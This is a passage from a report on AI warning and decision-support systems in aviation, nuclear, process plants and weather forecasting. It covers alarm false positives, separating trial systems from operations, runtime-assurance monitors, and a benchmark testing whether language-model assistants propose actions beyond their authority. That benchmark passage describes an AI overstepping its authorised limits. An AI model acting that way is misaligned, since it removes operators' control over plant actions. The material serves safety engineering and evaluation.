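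The last condition is the easiest to break, because crews have reason to feel reassured when the model is silent. The probability of an event then falls to about one in 99,000. Suppose existing alarms already catch 90 of the 100 events, and that their misses are independent of the model's. Together, the alarms and the model should miss only about one event. But if crews disregard the alarms whenever the model is silent, they will miss all ten events that the model misses, as many as the alarms missed before the model was installed.

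### Controllers and false conflict alerts

A common worry is that people who have had many false alarms will respond late, or not at all, to a true one (the "cry wolf" effect). Some of the best field evidence on this comes from conventional conflict-alert systems, which warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts at US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. For each alert, they determined whether it was true and whether and when the controller changed an aircraft's path. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with more false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded more slowly.

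They did neither. Those centres had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered ones were true. Controllers often acted before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research, covers five facilities and a slightly different count of 497 alerts. It found no link between false alerts and failures to keep aircraft properly separated.

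This is reassuring about experienced controllers with a fairly good alarm, but it is much weaker evidence about an alarm like the one in the worked example. More than half of these alerts were true, compared with 0.9% in the worked example, and the controllers could see the same aircraft on their own radar displays. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect. Less reassuringly, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to alert them but were less likely to follow the alert.

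Other counts of false alerts are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts and 91% of en route low-altitude warnings were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded. This approach is sensible, but it could count a true alert as a nuisance if the controller ignored it. An earlier FAA report by the same researchers, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007), found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

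The worst record comes from a system for upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that the system produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months and that experts judged 313 of them false. Its predictive value was therefore 0.6%, close to that in the worked example. Controllers received about one alert a day and a true one every five or six months. According to the paper, they could start to disregard the alerts, especially if other alarms make the same sound. The controllers also had other tools for anticipating conflicts, such as one that compares flight plans. The data include too few true alerts to measure how reliably controllers respond to them.

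### When people stop responding

Laboratory experiments show more clearly what produces the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues ran four, with 256 participants who had to answer alarms while doing other tasks. The alarms' predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm, most left a significant number unanswered if the predictive value was 50% or less. When they could check, the effect was much smaller. Making the check more laborious didn't change this, but giving participants another task to do at the same time did.

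These results help explain why the en route controllers did so well. The controllers had a radar picture to check alerts against, and the false alerts were not overwhelming. The results also suggest that an organisation should worry more about what else the recipient has to do than about how long a check takes.

Under the cost-loss rule, people should respond to every alarm of a given kind or to none, depending on whether the probability that an alarm is true is above the threshold. Some people do this, but many respond to about 80% of alarms if 80% are true, which psychologists call probability matching. When the event is rare, probability matching would miss almost every event. In the worked example, someone who matched the predictive value of 0.9% would check about 90 of the 10,089 warnings and probably find at most one or two of the 90 events, whereas someone following the rule would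 check every warning. Training for an early-warning system should therefore explain that a low predictive value is expected and is why people should check a warning instead of acting on it.

In a simulated traffic-monitoring task in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots also followed alerts less often as false alerts became more common, and they did better at their other task, which was similar to flying the aircraft. Paying less attention to a poor alarm can be a reasonable use of limited time. Driving experiments have been less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not.

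The evidence from hospitals is more discouraging than that from the en route centres. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from such monitors, and the effects were mainly negative in 30 of them. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

False alarms can also cancel out the benefit of a sensitive detector. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* compared two AI systems with a control group in about 3,000 colonoscopy patients. Both systems had detected every lesion when tested on their own. But doctors found significantly more growths than the control group only when they used the system with fewer false alarms, which had a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The systems may have differed in other ways too, but this result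 is a good reason not to choose between warning systems on sensitivity alone.

### Graded alarms

A single alarm that covers everything from faint suspicion to near certainty will have mediocre predictive value, and people will treat all its warnings alike. A graded alarm separates weaker warnings from stronger ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while an alarm system assessed 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. When the system flagged a container, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it and no way to check it.

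All the systems flagged 68 containers and were equally good at telling faulty ones from sound ones. They differed only in how they presented the result:

| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
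| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and missing one would usually be the more dangerous mistake in a real plant. If students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the three-stage system would have cut needless repairs from about 22 to 10, but faulty containers among the unanswered alerts only from 13 to 12.

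The scoring explains part of this. Students lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so by the cost-loss rule a repair was worthwhile only when the probability of a fault was above 50%. A student who ignored every alarm from the two-stage system would have lost fewer points than one who answered them all. Ignoring the yellow alerts was also the right choice in this game, but it would be a serious mistake where a missed fault cost 1,000 times as much as a check.

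A graded alarm can therefore move the cry-wolf effect to the lowest grade without removing it. Students treated the four-stage system's yellow alerts almost as if they meant "normal", though 18% were true. The obvious remedy is to give each grade its own response, so that yellow means "check this" and red means "act". Beller and colleagues report that pilots who tried the Munich landing aid suggested something similar, with a firm instruction to go around near 1,000 feet if the earlier advisory didn't lead to a stable approach.

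More grades don't always help. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, three alert levels were no better than two.

### Learned warnings of faults on airliners

Recent tests on airline data show what learned models can detect before a part fails. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, assembled recordings from 71,451 flights by Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s. They focused on the bleed-air system, which on most airliners takes compressed air from the engines to supply the cabin and other equipment, and on the equivalent system on the 787. Maintenance logs gave the dates of real faults, which covered nine combinations of aircraft type and fault.

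The researchers labelled the last 100 flights before each fault as "warning" flights. For comparison, they used normal flights that were more than 500 flights before any fault and more than 50 after one. A model had to flag at least 10% of the warning flights. Even that low rate, ten alerts over 100 flights, could give an airline plenty of notice to inspect a valve and plan a repair.

At that setting, the best classifier had an average predictive value of 60%, ranging from 29% for the 787's cabin air compressors to 100% for a sensing-line fault on the A320. It had learned from both normal and warning flights. Models that learned only what normal flights look like did much worse, and the best of the specialised ones averaged 23%. Normal flights vary so much that a faint early symptom doesn't stand out. These models' poor performance is unfortunate because operators have far more records of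 healthy aircraft than of failing ones.

A predictive value of 60% would be excellent for a warning that only triggers an inspection, but airlines should expect a lower value in service, because predictive value depends on how common warning flights (those within 100 flights of a fault) are. If warning flights made up 10% of the test flights, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.7%. If they made up only 1% of an airline's flights, the same model's predictive value would fall to about 12%. The test also left out flights made between 100 and 500 flights before a fault, which may be the hardest to classify, and a working system would have to classify them.

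The 10% target doesn't guarantee an early warning for each fault either. A model could meet it by flagging many flights before one fault and none before another, or by flagging only the last ten flights before each. Airlines would need to know how many separate faults the model caught and how many flights before each fault the first alert came.

### Learned warnings on drones and in flight tests

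Small drones are cheap enough to damage on purpose, so researchers can measure how detection trades off against false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) applied statistical methods from particle physics to sensor data from drones with damaged blades. The first two columns below give its results on held-out data. The third applies the example's arithmetic, assuming one flight in 100 has a damaged blade.

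| Damage detected | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 69.4% | 1.4% |

The three other methods in the comparison had more false alarms at every level. The researchers consider the 80% setting acceptable because missing a fault is worse than a false alarm. They are probably right if someone can inspect the blades in a minute between flights. At 95%, the system gives a warning on more than two-thirds of healthy flights, so the operator might as well inspect the blades every time.

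The paper also reports that, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the system detected 81% of the smaller damage and 93% of the larger. These results are much better than the figures in the table and hard to reconcile with them, so an operator would be wise to plan for the table's figures.

Another warning sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, which occurs when a system is close to losing control. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) used this to forecast when a four-rotor drone would lose control. Its method warned before all 34 losses of control in one set of flights, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%, with 95% confidence. The set had only 11 flights without a loss of control, so even if none of them had produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 24%.

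A long average lead time can be misleading too. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) tested a model that detects hesitant, changeable steering as a sign that a drone is unsure of its route. In two sets of test flights, the first warning came on average 50.2 and 42.4 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. The drones were only about 3.5 metres from the obstacles at the time, so they must have been closing at an average of roughly five centimetres a second, presumably because they were hesitating. A drone flying steadily at five metres a second would cover the same distance in half a second, and might show no hesitation for the model to detect. Some drones also hesitated and then flew on safely, so even perfect detection of uncertainty would produce false alarms about danger.

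*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that lets the user choose what share of unsafe cases it may miss. The monitor predicts where the aircraft is heading and compares this with examples of unsafe flights. The result is a p-value, which is small if the current flight would be unusual among the unsafe ones. The monitor alerts the pilot unless the p-value is below the chosen miss rate. If that rate is 5%, no more than about 5% of unsafe cases should escape an alert.

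In simulations, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. This guarantee is useful because a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But it holds only if new flights resemble the examples, which is hard to ensure when testing a new aircraft. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that alerted constantly would satisfy it.

### Whether the landing aid tells pilots anything new

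The Munich landing aid has a much higher predictive value than most of these systems, at 85% on recorded flights. One reason is that unstable approaches are far more common than the failures in the worked example. At an airline with a tenth as many unstable approaches, the same model's predictive value would be about 36%.

Before the pilots' trial, Beller and colleagues reproduced in their simulator 88 unstable approaches from an airline whose data had not been used to train the model. The model flagged only 21 of them (24%), compared with 53% in the original test. The change of airline, airport or simulated aircraft could each explain the drop. The team then adjusted the airspeed input and the alert threshold, but the model did no better in the trial.

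False alarms during an approach could do more harm than waste a few seconds. One pilot described getting a false message during a busy approach and letting one parameter go out of limits while looking for the one that was supposedly wrong. The same pilot said that a late message could encourage a crew to think they can still land when they should go around. An early warning is safe only if checking it takes little time and attention when it arrives, which may not be the case on final approach.

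Four of the pilots also rated their awareness of the situation higher when the aid was on, at 9.6 compared with 8.2 on a scale that ends at 11. Beller and colleagues count this as a benefit, but four people's ratings are weak evidence. The message also appeared only twice in the trial, so much of the pilots' confidence may have come from seeing a blank display, and the display was usually blank on unstable approaches too.

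SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), which includes a review by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reports that pilots in earlier focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do about it. Beller and colleagues suspect that the model is best at the obvious cases, which pilots already notice. The en route controllers who acted before their alerts are another sign that a warning may be correct and early but tell people nothing new. The reviewers wanted more testing and thought it too early to take a regulatory position. One useful test would be to pause the simulator at six miles and ask the pilots whether the approach will be stable, because the most important cases are those the model gets right and the pilots get wrong.

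## Whether a system on trial can be kept apart from the system in service

The most realistic test of the Munich landing aid would be on real approaches, with passengers aboard. But a pilot who sees a STABILIZE message may act on it, and an unapproved aid would then have affected a flight. Any organisation that tests a warning system in live operations has the same problem. Engineers use wiring, software and procedures to limit what the output can affect, because labelling it "experimental" isn't enough.

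The table lists five common arrangements, from strictest to loosest. An organisation can combine them, for example by running a system in shadow mode behind a one-way link.

| Arrangement | How it limits the AI | What a fault in the AI can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode with hidden output | Nobody in operations sees the output | The later decision about putting the system into service |
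| One-way data link | Data reach the AI, but it can't send anything back over the link | Anyone who reads the output on the AI's side |
| Separate display | Staff see the output on its own screen, away from approved instruments | Their attention and their decisions |
| Recommendation needing confirmation | The system acts only after a person approves | Any action that the person wrongly approves |
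| Bounded action with a verified fallback | The system acts alone, within limits that simpler equipment enforces | Everything inside the limits, and how often the fallback has to step in |

### From hidden output to limited control

In shadow mode, an airline could record the landing aid's score at four miles on every flight, then check which approaches became unstable. A false alarm couldn't distract a crew because no crew would see it.

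A fault could still do harm if the AI shares equipment with the operational system. For example, a program that requests sensor readings too often could slow the network that carries the alarms. Giving the AI a copy of the data is safer. The organisers should also decide in advance what to do if a hidden prediction looks serious. An evaluator who sees a forecast of gearbox failure can't reasonably keep quiet for the sake of the trial, so somebody needs the authority to order an inspection.

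Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the warnings, because they never receive any.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. A typical design uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the AI's side. An attacker who takes over the AI's computer still can't send a command to the plant by this route. Because the receiver can't signal that a message was lost, the sender has to repeat data or add error-correcting codes. The link also doesn't stop an engineer from reading the AI's output and telephoning the control room.

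With a separate display, the approved instruments keep working if the AI's computer crashes. But a false message can still distract people at a busy moment, and a blank screen can reassure them when they should be worried.

A confirmation step stops the system from acting alone, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the recommendation. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the 1990s experiments had the authority to leave it running.

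Bounded action removes the need for a person to approve each step. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives examples such as capping a value in conventional software or physically preventing a valve from opening too far. If every possible combination of outputs within the limits is safe, nobody has to detect the AI's mistakes. However, Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits. The developer still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

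### Runtime assurance

Fixed limits can be so tight that they remove most of the benefit of using AI. Runtime assurance allows more freedom. An advanced component operates only while a simpler, verified monitor can still hand control to a verified fallback in time. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the principle behind "Simplex" architectures. One version works even if nobody can inspect the advanced component's internals.

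Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a tank whose level must never exceed 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute. The monitor checks it once a minute, and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. Between one check and the valve closing after the next, the level could rise by 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4 metres. The monitor must therefore take over if it finds the level above 9.6 metres. In general, it must take over when

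current value + fastest rise × (time between checks + time to respond) > limit.

The tank won't overflow as long as the level sensor, the monitor and the valve all work, however badly the AI behaves. The monitor should have its own sensor, because if it shared one with the AI, a stuck sensor could give both a wrong reading.

A poor AI controller can still make an accident more likely by triggering the fallback too often, as poor advice did with the chemical reactor's shutdown system in the earlier example.

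Tank level is easy to monitor because it is a single measurement, but it is much harder to tell whether a camera image is too unlike the training data for a model to interpret. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's confidence score as a probability. Finding a fallback is also difficult, since engineers tend to use AI where conventional equipment can't do the job. The fallback is then likely to be a person, who needs far more time to take over than a valve needs to close.

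### Safety nets for collision avoidance

In collision avoidance, engineers can sometimes find a neural network's errors before the aircraft flies. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses instructions using tables that score every possible instruction in each situation. The raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Even a heavily reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least four gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can approximate these tables in much less space, but in some situations it will choose a different instruction, which could turn the aircraft towards the other aircraft.

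Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested a remedy at the German Aerospace Center. They trained networks to reproduce the tables, then ran them on every situation in the tables. Wherever a network gave the wrong instruction, they stored the right one in a correction table, called a safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if there is no entry.

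The researchers used two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The numbers of situations and corrections below follow from their figures (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte):

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations listed | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Situations needing correction | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
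| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

On a desktop workstation, both systems took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on average to produce an output, and collision-avoidance equipment needs only about one output a second.

For the listed situations, the combined system always agrees with the original table. This is much stronger evidence than a trial without failures, because the researchers checked every case instead of a sample. But it doesn't show that the original table is right, and the combined system will repeat any mistakes in it.

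The guarantee also applies only to the listed situations. Real aircraft are usually between these, so the system uses the nearest listed situation. The horizontal system lists 41 bearings to the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the bearing it uses could be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error puts the other aircraft about 4,400 feet to one side of its true position. The original tables deal with this by interpolating between neighbouring scores. An earlier safety-net study proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

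Christensen and colleagues report that their safety nets are smaller than the table, by a factor of almost 1,000 for turns and more than ten for climbs and descents. But that table is the four-gigabyte one for a larger system. The simplified systems barely need compressing, because storing one byte for the right instruction in each listed situation would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. That is less space than the safety nets use, and it would give the same answers. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB.

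The results therefore show that the correction method works, but they do not yet show that it saves space in systems where storage is limited. The full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 53,792 in the test. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers to check the network against, and nobody has one for worn pumps or missing hazards.

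### A proposed assistant at CERN

In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) plan to loosen the separation between trial and service in steps. The Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects particle collisions in ALICE, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and ALICE can't record physics data without it. Operators watch the detector around the clock and use alarms, logs and written procedures to diagnose faults. The proposed assistant would use a language model to search approved documents and past incidents, then suggest causes and remedies, citing its sources.

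The pilot version would run on an isolated network with no internet connection. It could read measurements, alarm histories and documents, but could not carry out any control action. Later, the assistant could offer "Quick Commands", which are pre-approved procedures such as resetting certain circuit boards under known safe conditions. Each would have to pass several checks:

- Only staff with the right role could see or use the command.
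- The assistant would explain its proposal and show exactly which operations it would trigger.
- The operator would have to confirm it.
- Conventional software would then check the state of the detector and block the command if, for example, there was a conflicting alarm.

These checks should prevent a reset at a dangerous moment, but a needless reset at a permitted moment would still go through unless the operator noticed that it was needless.

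The assistant would be "read-only" in the sense that it could not change the detector's settings, but it would still send alerts and a health status to the operators' control panels. Data would therefore flow in both directions, unlike with a one-way link, and a fault could display a reassuring status next to a genuine alarm. Engineers would also need to show that a flood of messages from the assistant could not delay ordinary messages.

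The project is a proposal with no results yet. The researchers plan to ask operators whether each suggestion was correct, time the diagnoses, and count manual interventions, which they hope will fall. The number of interventions could fall because there are fewer problems or because operators have stopped intervening. Operators who judge a suggestion after following it may also share its mistake. A period in shadow mode would give the team independent diagnoses to compare with the assistant's. ALICE is a sensible place to try this, since the most likely harm from a wrong suggestion is lost data.

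### A right diagnosis with the wrong action

An assistant can find the right fault and still recommend something it has no business recommending. ADMITBench is a framework for testing whether language models do this in process plants. It has three authority settings:

- **A0, advisory:** the model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior, but may not issue instructions to change the plant.
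- **A1, supervised:** the model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** the model may propose actions from a fixed list within set operating limits.

The model's authority can decrease during an incident, for example if sensors become unreliable, but the model's assessment that stronger action is necessary can't increase it.

The model's answer goes into an action record, which contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks made, the model's confidence and a way to reverse the action. A conventional program compares this record with a profile of the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures. The record must pass five gates:

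1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The model has understood the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision upwards.
4. The model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action.
5. The physical consequences are acceptable over a period that the model can't shorten.

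A record that fails any gate gets no score. For those that pass, evidence and understanding of the hazard each count for 15% of the score, the quality of the action under the plant's rules for 20%, physical consequences for 30% and usefulness for 20%. Without the gates, a forbidden action with full marks for everything else would score 80%, which would look like a good result.

Misra and colleagues give the example of a heat-producing chemical reactor that loses its cooling. A model may correctly diagnose the loss of cooling, yet recommend a remedy that relies on a suspect flow reading, breaks a procedure or comes too late. A test of diagnosis alone would count this as a success. Conversely, a model that can't identify the exact cause may pass if it recommends holding the plant steady and calling for help. In one of the distillation-column cases, the model must escalate the problem because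 it isn't authorised to act directly.

The first release of ADMITBench has only two plant profiles, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and the same project wrote both. It reports no model scores and has no hidden test cases. Its verdicts also depend on the profile, so a mistake in the plant's listed procedures could make a dangerous recommendation eligible. Two of the four authors work for the company Refiant, and two are at Imperial College London. A profile written by engineers with no commercial interest in the framework would test it better. ADMITBench also does not measure what operators do with the advice, which is where separation often fails.

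### Nuclear regulators on separation

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators say they know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Confidence may therefore have to come from the rest of the system, such as conventional equipment that limits the AI's outputs, isolation from other systems, and several independent layers of protection.

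The regulators also describe how a system can affect safety without being connected to any safety equipment. Suppose an AI system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. A one-way link would not prevent this, because the advice reaches the turbine through the maintenance schedule. ISO/IEC TR 5469 would put this system at usage level C, because it is outside the safety function but can affect it.

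For this reason, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), another report for ONR, expects a developer to argue explicitly that the AI does not interfere with safety functions. A diagram showing no wired connection between them would not be enough. Adelard rates advisory systems as generally low risk, but potentially high risk if they could mislead operators about critical decisions. Frequent false alarms can also count as interference because they put extra strain on operators and other equipment.

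None of this is binding, because the three regulators state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and the two Adelard reports are research. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of the first of three phases. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published in April, describes discussions with industry about two uses of image-analysing models. ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing rules, but said the report was not a formal regulatory position. It also found few examples of AI in nuclear operations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. At the time, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still preparing a document on safety and security.

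ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an international project with a similar result. Its participants saw great potential in using AI for real-time monitoring, but found this use difficult to justify technically. For now, a British operator has to make its own case for separation under the general duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

### How separation erodes

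A trial system can stop being separate from the system in service even if nobody changes the wiring. Suppose a control room puts a trial system that predicts pump failures on a spare screen. After six months without a serious miss, operators check it before the approved instruments. A supervisor reduces pump patrols from every hour to every four hours. Somebody else raises the threshold of a vibration alarm that keeps going off, because the new system seems to give earlier warnings. The system is still officially on trial, but if its computer stops for an update, the plant has less protection than it had before the trial began.

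The organisation can guard against reliance on the trial system by allowing only changes to staffing, alarms or inspections that would be acceptable without it. It can also check for reliance by switching the system off for a week, with the established checks in place. If staff struggle to do their normal work, they have been relying on the system.

Unapproved AI tools bypass the separation between trial and service. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of such tools in Australian critical infrastructure. "Shadow AI" means AI used without the organisation's approval and is unrelated to shadow mode. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists from 27 organisations: ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes.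 Three researchers coded the first six together to agree on an approach, then coded the rest independently and compared their interpretations.

Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations reported unapproved use of AI tools. The other organisation had blocked such tools early on. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people used unapproved tools. Staff mostly wanted help with drafting, research and code, and many kept using unapproved tools after their employers supplied approved ones. Some gave public chatbots engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts meant for regulators. One organisation's data-protection software recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

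Participants reported no unapproved AI in safety-critical functions and no autonomous agents. That is reassuring, but the researchers mainly interviewed senior people, who could report only the use they knew about, and nobody had approved or registered these tools. The participants also came from professional networks in three sectors, so the results can't show how common unapproved use is elsewhere. The study is better evidence that managers across these organisations knew about unapproved use and had not managed to stop it.

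Even ordinary office use can affect operations. If an engineer asks a chatbot to summarise a pump manual and pastes the answer into a maintenance procedure, a technician may follow a wrong instruction without knowing AI wrote it. A one-way link can't prevent this, and neither can a ban on websites if the engineer photographs the screen with a phone. Approved software can cause similar problems. Some participants said suppliers had switched on AI features in existing products before anyone had assessed them.

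Many of the organisations preferred monitoring, training and approved alternatives to strict bans, partly because they feared bans would push people onto personal devices. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that the training covered sensitive data but rarely dealt with unapproved AI directly. Requiring authors to mark AI-drafted passages in draft procedures and safety documents would also help, because reviewers could then check those passages against the original manual.

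## AI weather forecasts and official warnings

Airlines, ports and emergency services depend on official weather forecasts, and a hurricane forecast can lead officials to evacuate stretches of coast. Forecasters let experimental AI models influence these forecasts, sometimes within months of first seeing a model, rather than keeping them behind one-way links during trials. They later publish the size of each model's errors, so forecasting has an unusually full public record of experimental AI systems running beside operational ones, and of a few being promoted to operational use.

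### Two ways to compute a forecast

Physics models and learned models both start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A physics model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for motion, heat and moisture step by step, which requires a supercomputer. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. The network predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, until the forecast covers 10 or 15 days.

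AI weather models are very fast once trained. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one Google AI chip. This speed makes it easier to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 300 of 1,000 forecasts take a storm over a city, the risk is roughly 30%, provided the ensemble's past percentages have matched how often the predicted events happened. DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

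Learned weather models still depend on physics models. They train mostly on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics model, and they start their forecasts from current conditions that weather centres estimate in a similar way.

A storm's track is easier to learn than its intensity, meaning its strongest sustained wind. Large-scale winds steer the storm, and a coarse grid captures them well. Intensity depends on what happens around the core, which may be only a few tens of kilometres across, while each square of DeepMind's grid is 28 kilometres wide. DeepMind therefore trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather. Its researchers say it is still unclear how the model predicts so accurately at this resolution.

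### How forecasters keep score

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff settle where each storm actually went and measure how far away each predicted position was. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, also compare the forecasts with a deliberately simple baseline, which knows only the storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms. Skill is the percentage improvement on that baseline:

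skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error three days ahead was 293.5 nautical miles for the baseline and 81.4 for the official forecast, which gives a skill of 72%. An easy season reduces both errors, so it won't raise the skill much.

The NHC compares models only when all of them had a forecast, so skipping difficult storms can't improve a model's average. It also scores the forecasts that forecasters could have used at the time. The big physics models finish after the official forecast is due, so the NHC takes the previous run, usually six hours old, and shifts it to fit the storm's current position. Developers of engineering aids could easily get this wrong, for example by testing a maintenance model on sensor data that arrived a day after the maintenance decision was due.

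### One official source of warnings

Anyone in the United States can publish a weather forecast, but the National Weather Service, which includes the NHC, is the government's only official source of warnings about dangerous weather. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, encourages other countries to have a single authoritative source too. The reason is much the same as for the rule on resolution advisories after Überlingen. A family that reads in one place that a storm will hit Louisiana, and in another that it will hit Florida, has more time than the Tupolev's crew had, but is hardly better able to judge which forecast is right.

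DeepMind publishes its cyclone forecasts on a public website, Weather Lab, but a note at the end of its model announcement refers readers to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

Forecasters can use an AI model as guidance while it is still labeled "experimental". The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* reports that the NHC and its partners tested the new AI tools thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them as guidance during the 2025 season, when the DeepMind model was still experimental. In practice, the label meant that forecasters could consider the model's output but could not issue it as an official forecast. It also meant that the output was not guaranteed to arrive on time, and according to Cangialosi and colleagues, the output of some AI models often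 did not.

Weather forecasting uses "experimental" more loosely than engineering usually does, where nobody may base an official decision on an experimental system. The looser meaning works in forecasting because forecasters weigh a dozen or more models, all of them fallible, and can still issue a forecast if one is missing. It would be much riskier in a control room with a single alarm.

### The AI models that became operational

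The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose physics model is among the best in the world, was the first to put an AI forecasting system into operation. It had published experimental forecasts from its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) since 2023, and made the system operational on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed that July. ECMWF had found that AIFS outperformed its physics model on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

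The 2025 hurricane season confirmed the result for tracks. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the AI model beat ECMWF's physics model on track but had essentially no skill on intensity. A later article, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), describes its intensity forecasts as worse than climatology because they vastly underestimated how strong storms would become.

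An operational model can therefore be useless for one of the jobs people might give it. AI isn't the only reason, since ECMWF's physics model also had little or no intensity skill in the NHC's 2025 figures. Forecasters who know this can use either model for the track and other sources for wind speed, but a newcomer who assumed an operational model was good at everything could badly underestimate a hurricane's winds.

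In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the AI model's intensity error by two-thirds in tests on storms from 2025. The correction currently applies only to the single forecast, but professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble. Tests on a past season are also weaker evidence than a season of live forecasts.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, launched three operational systems on 17 December 2025:

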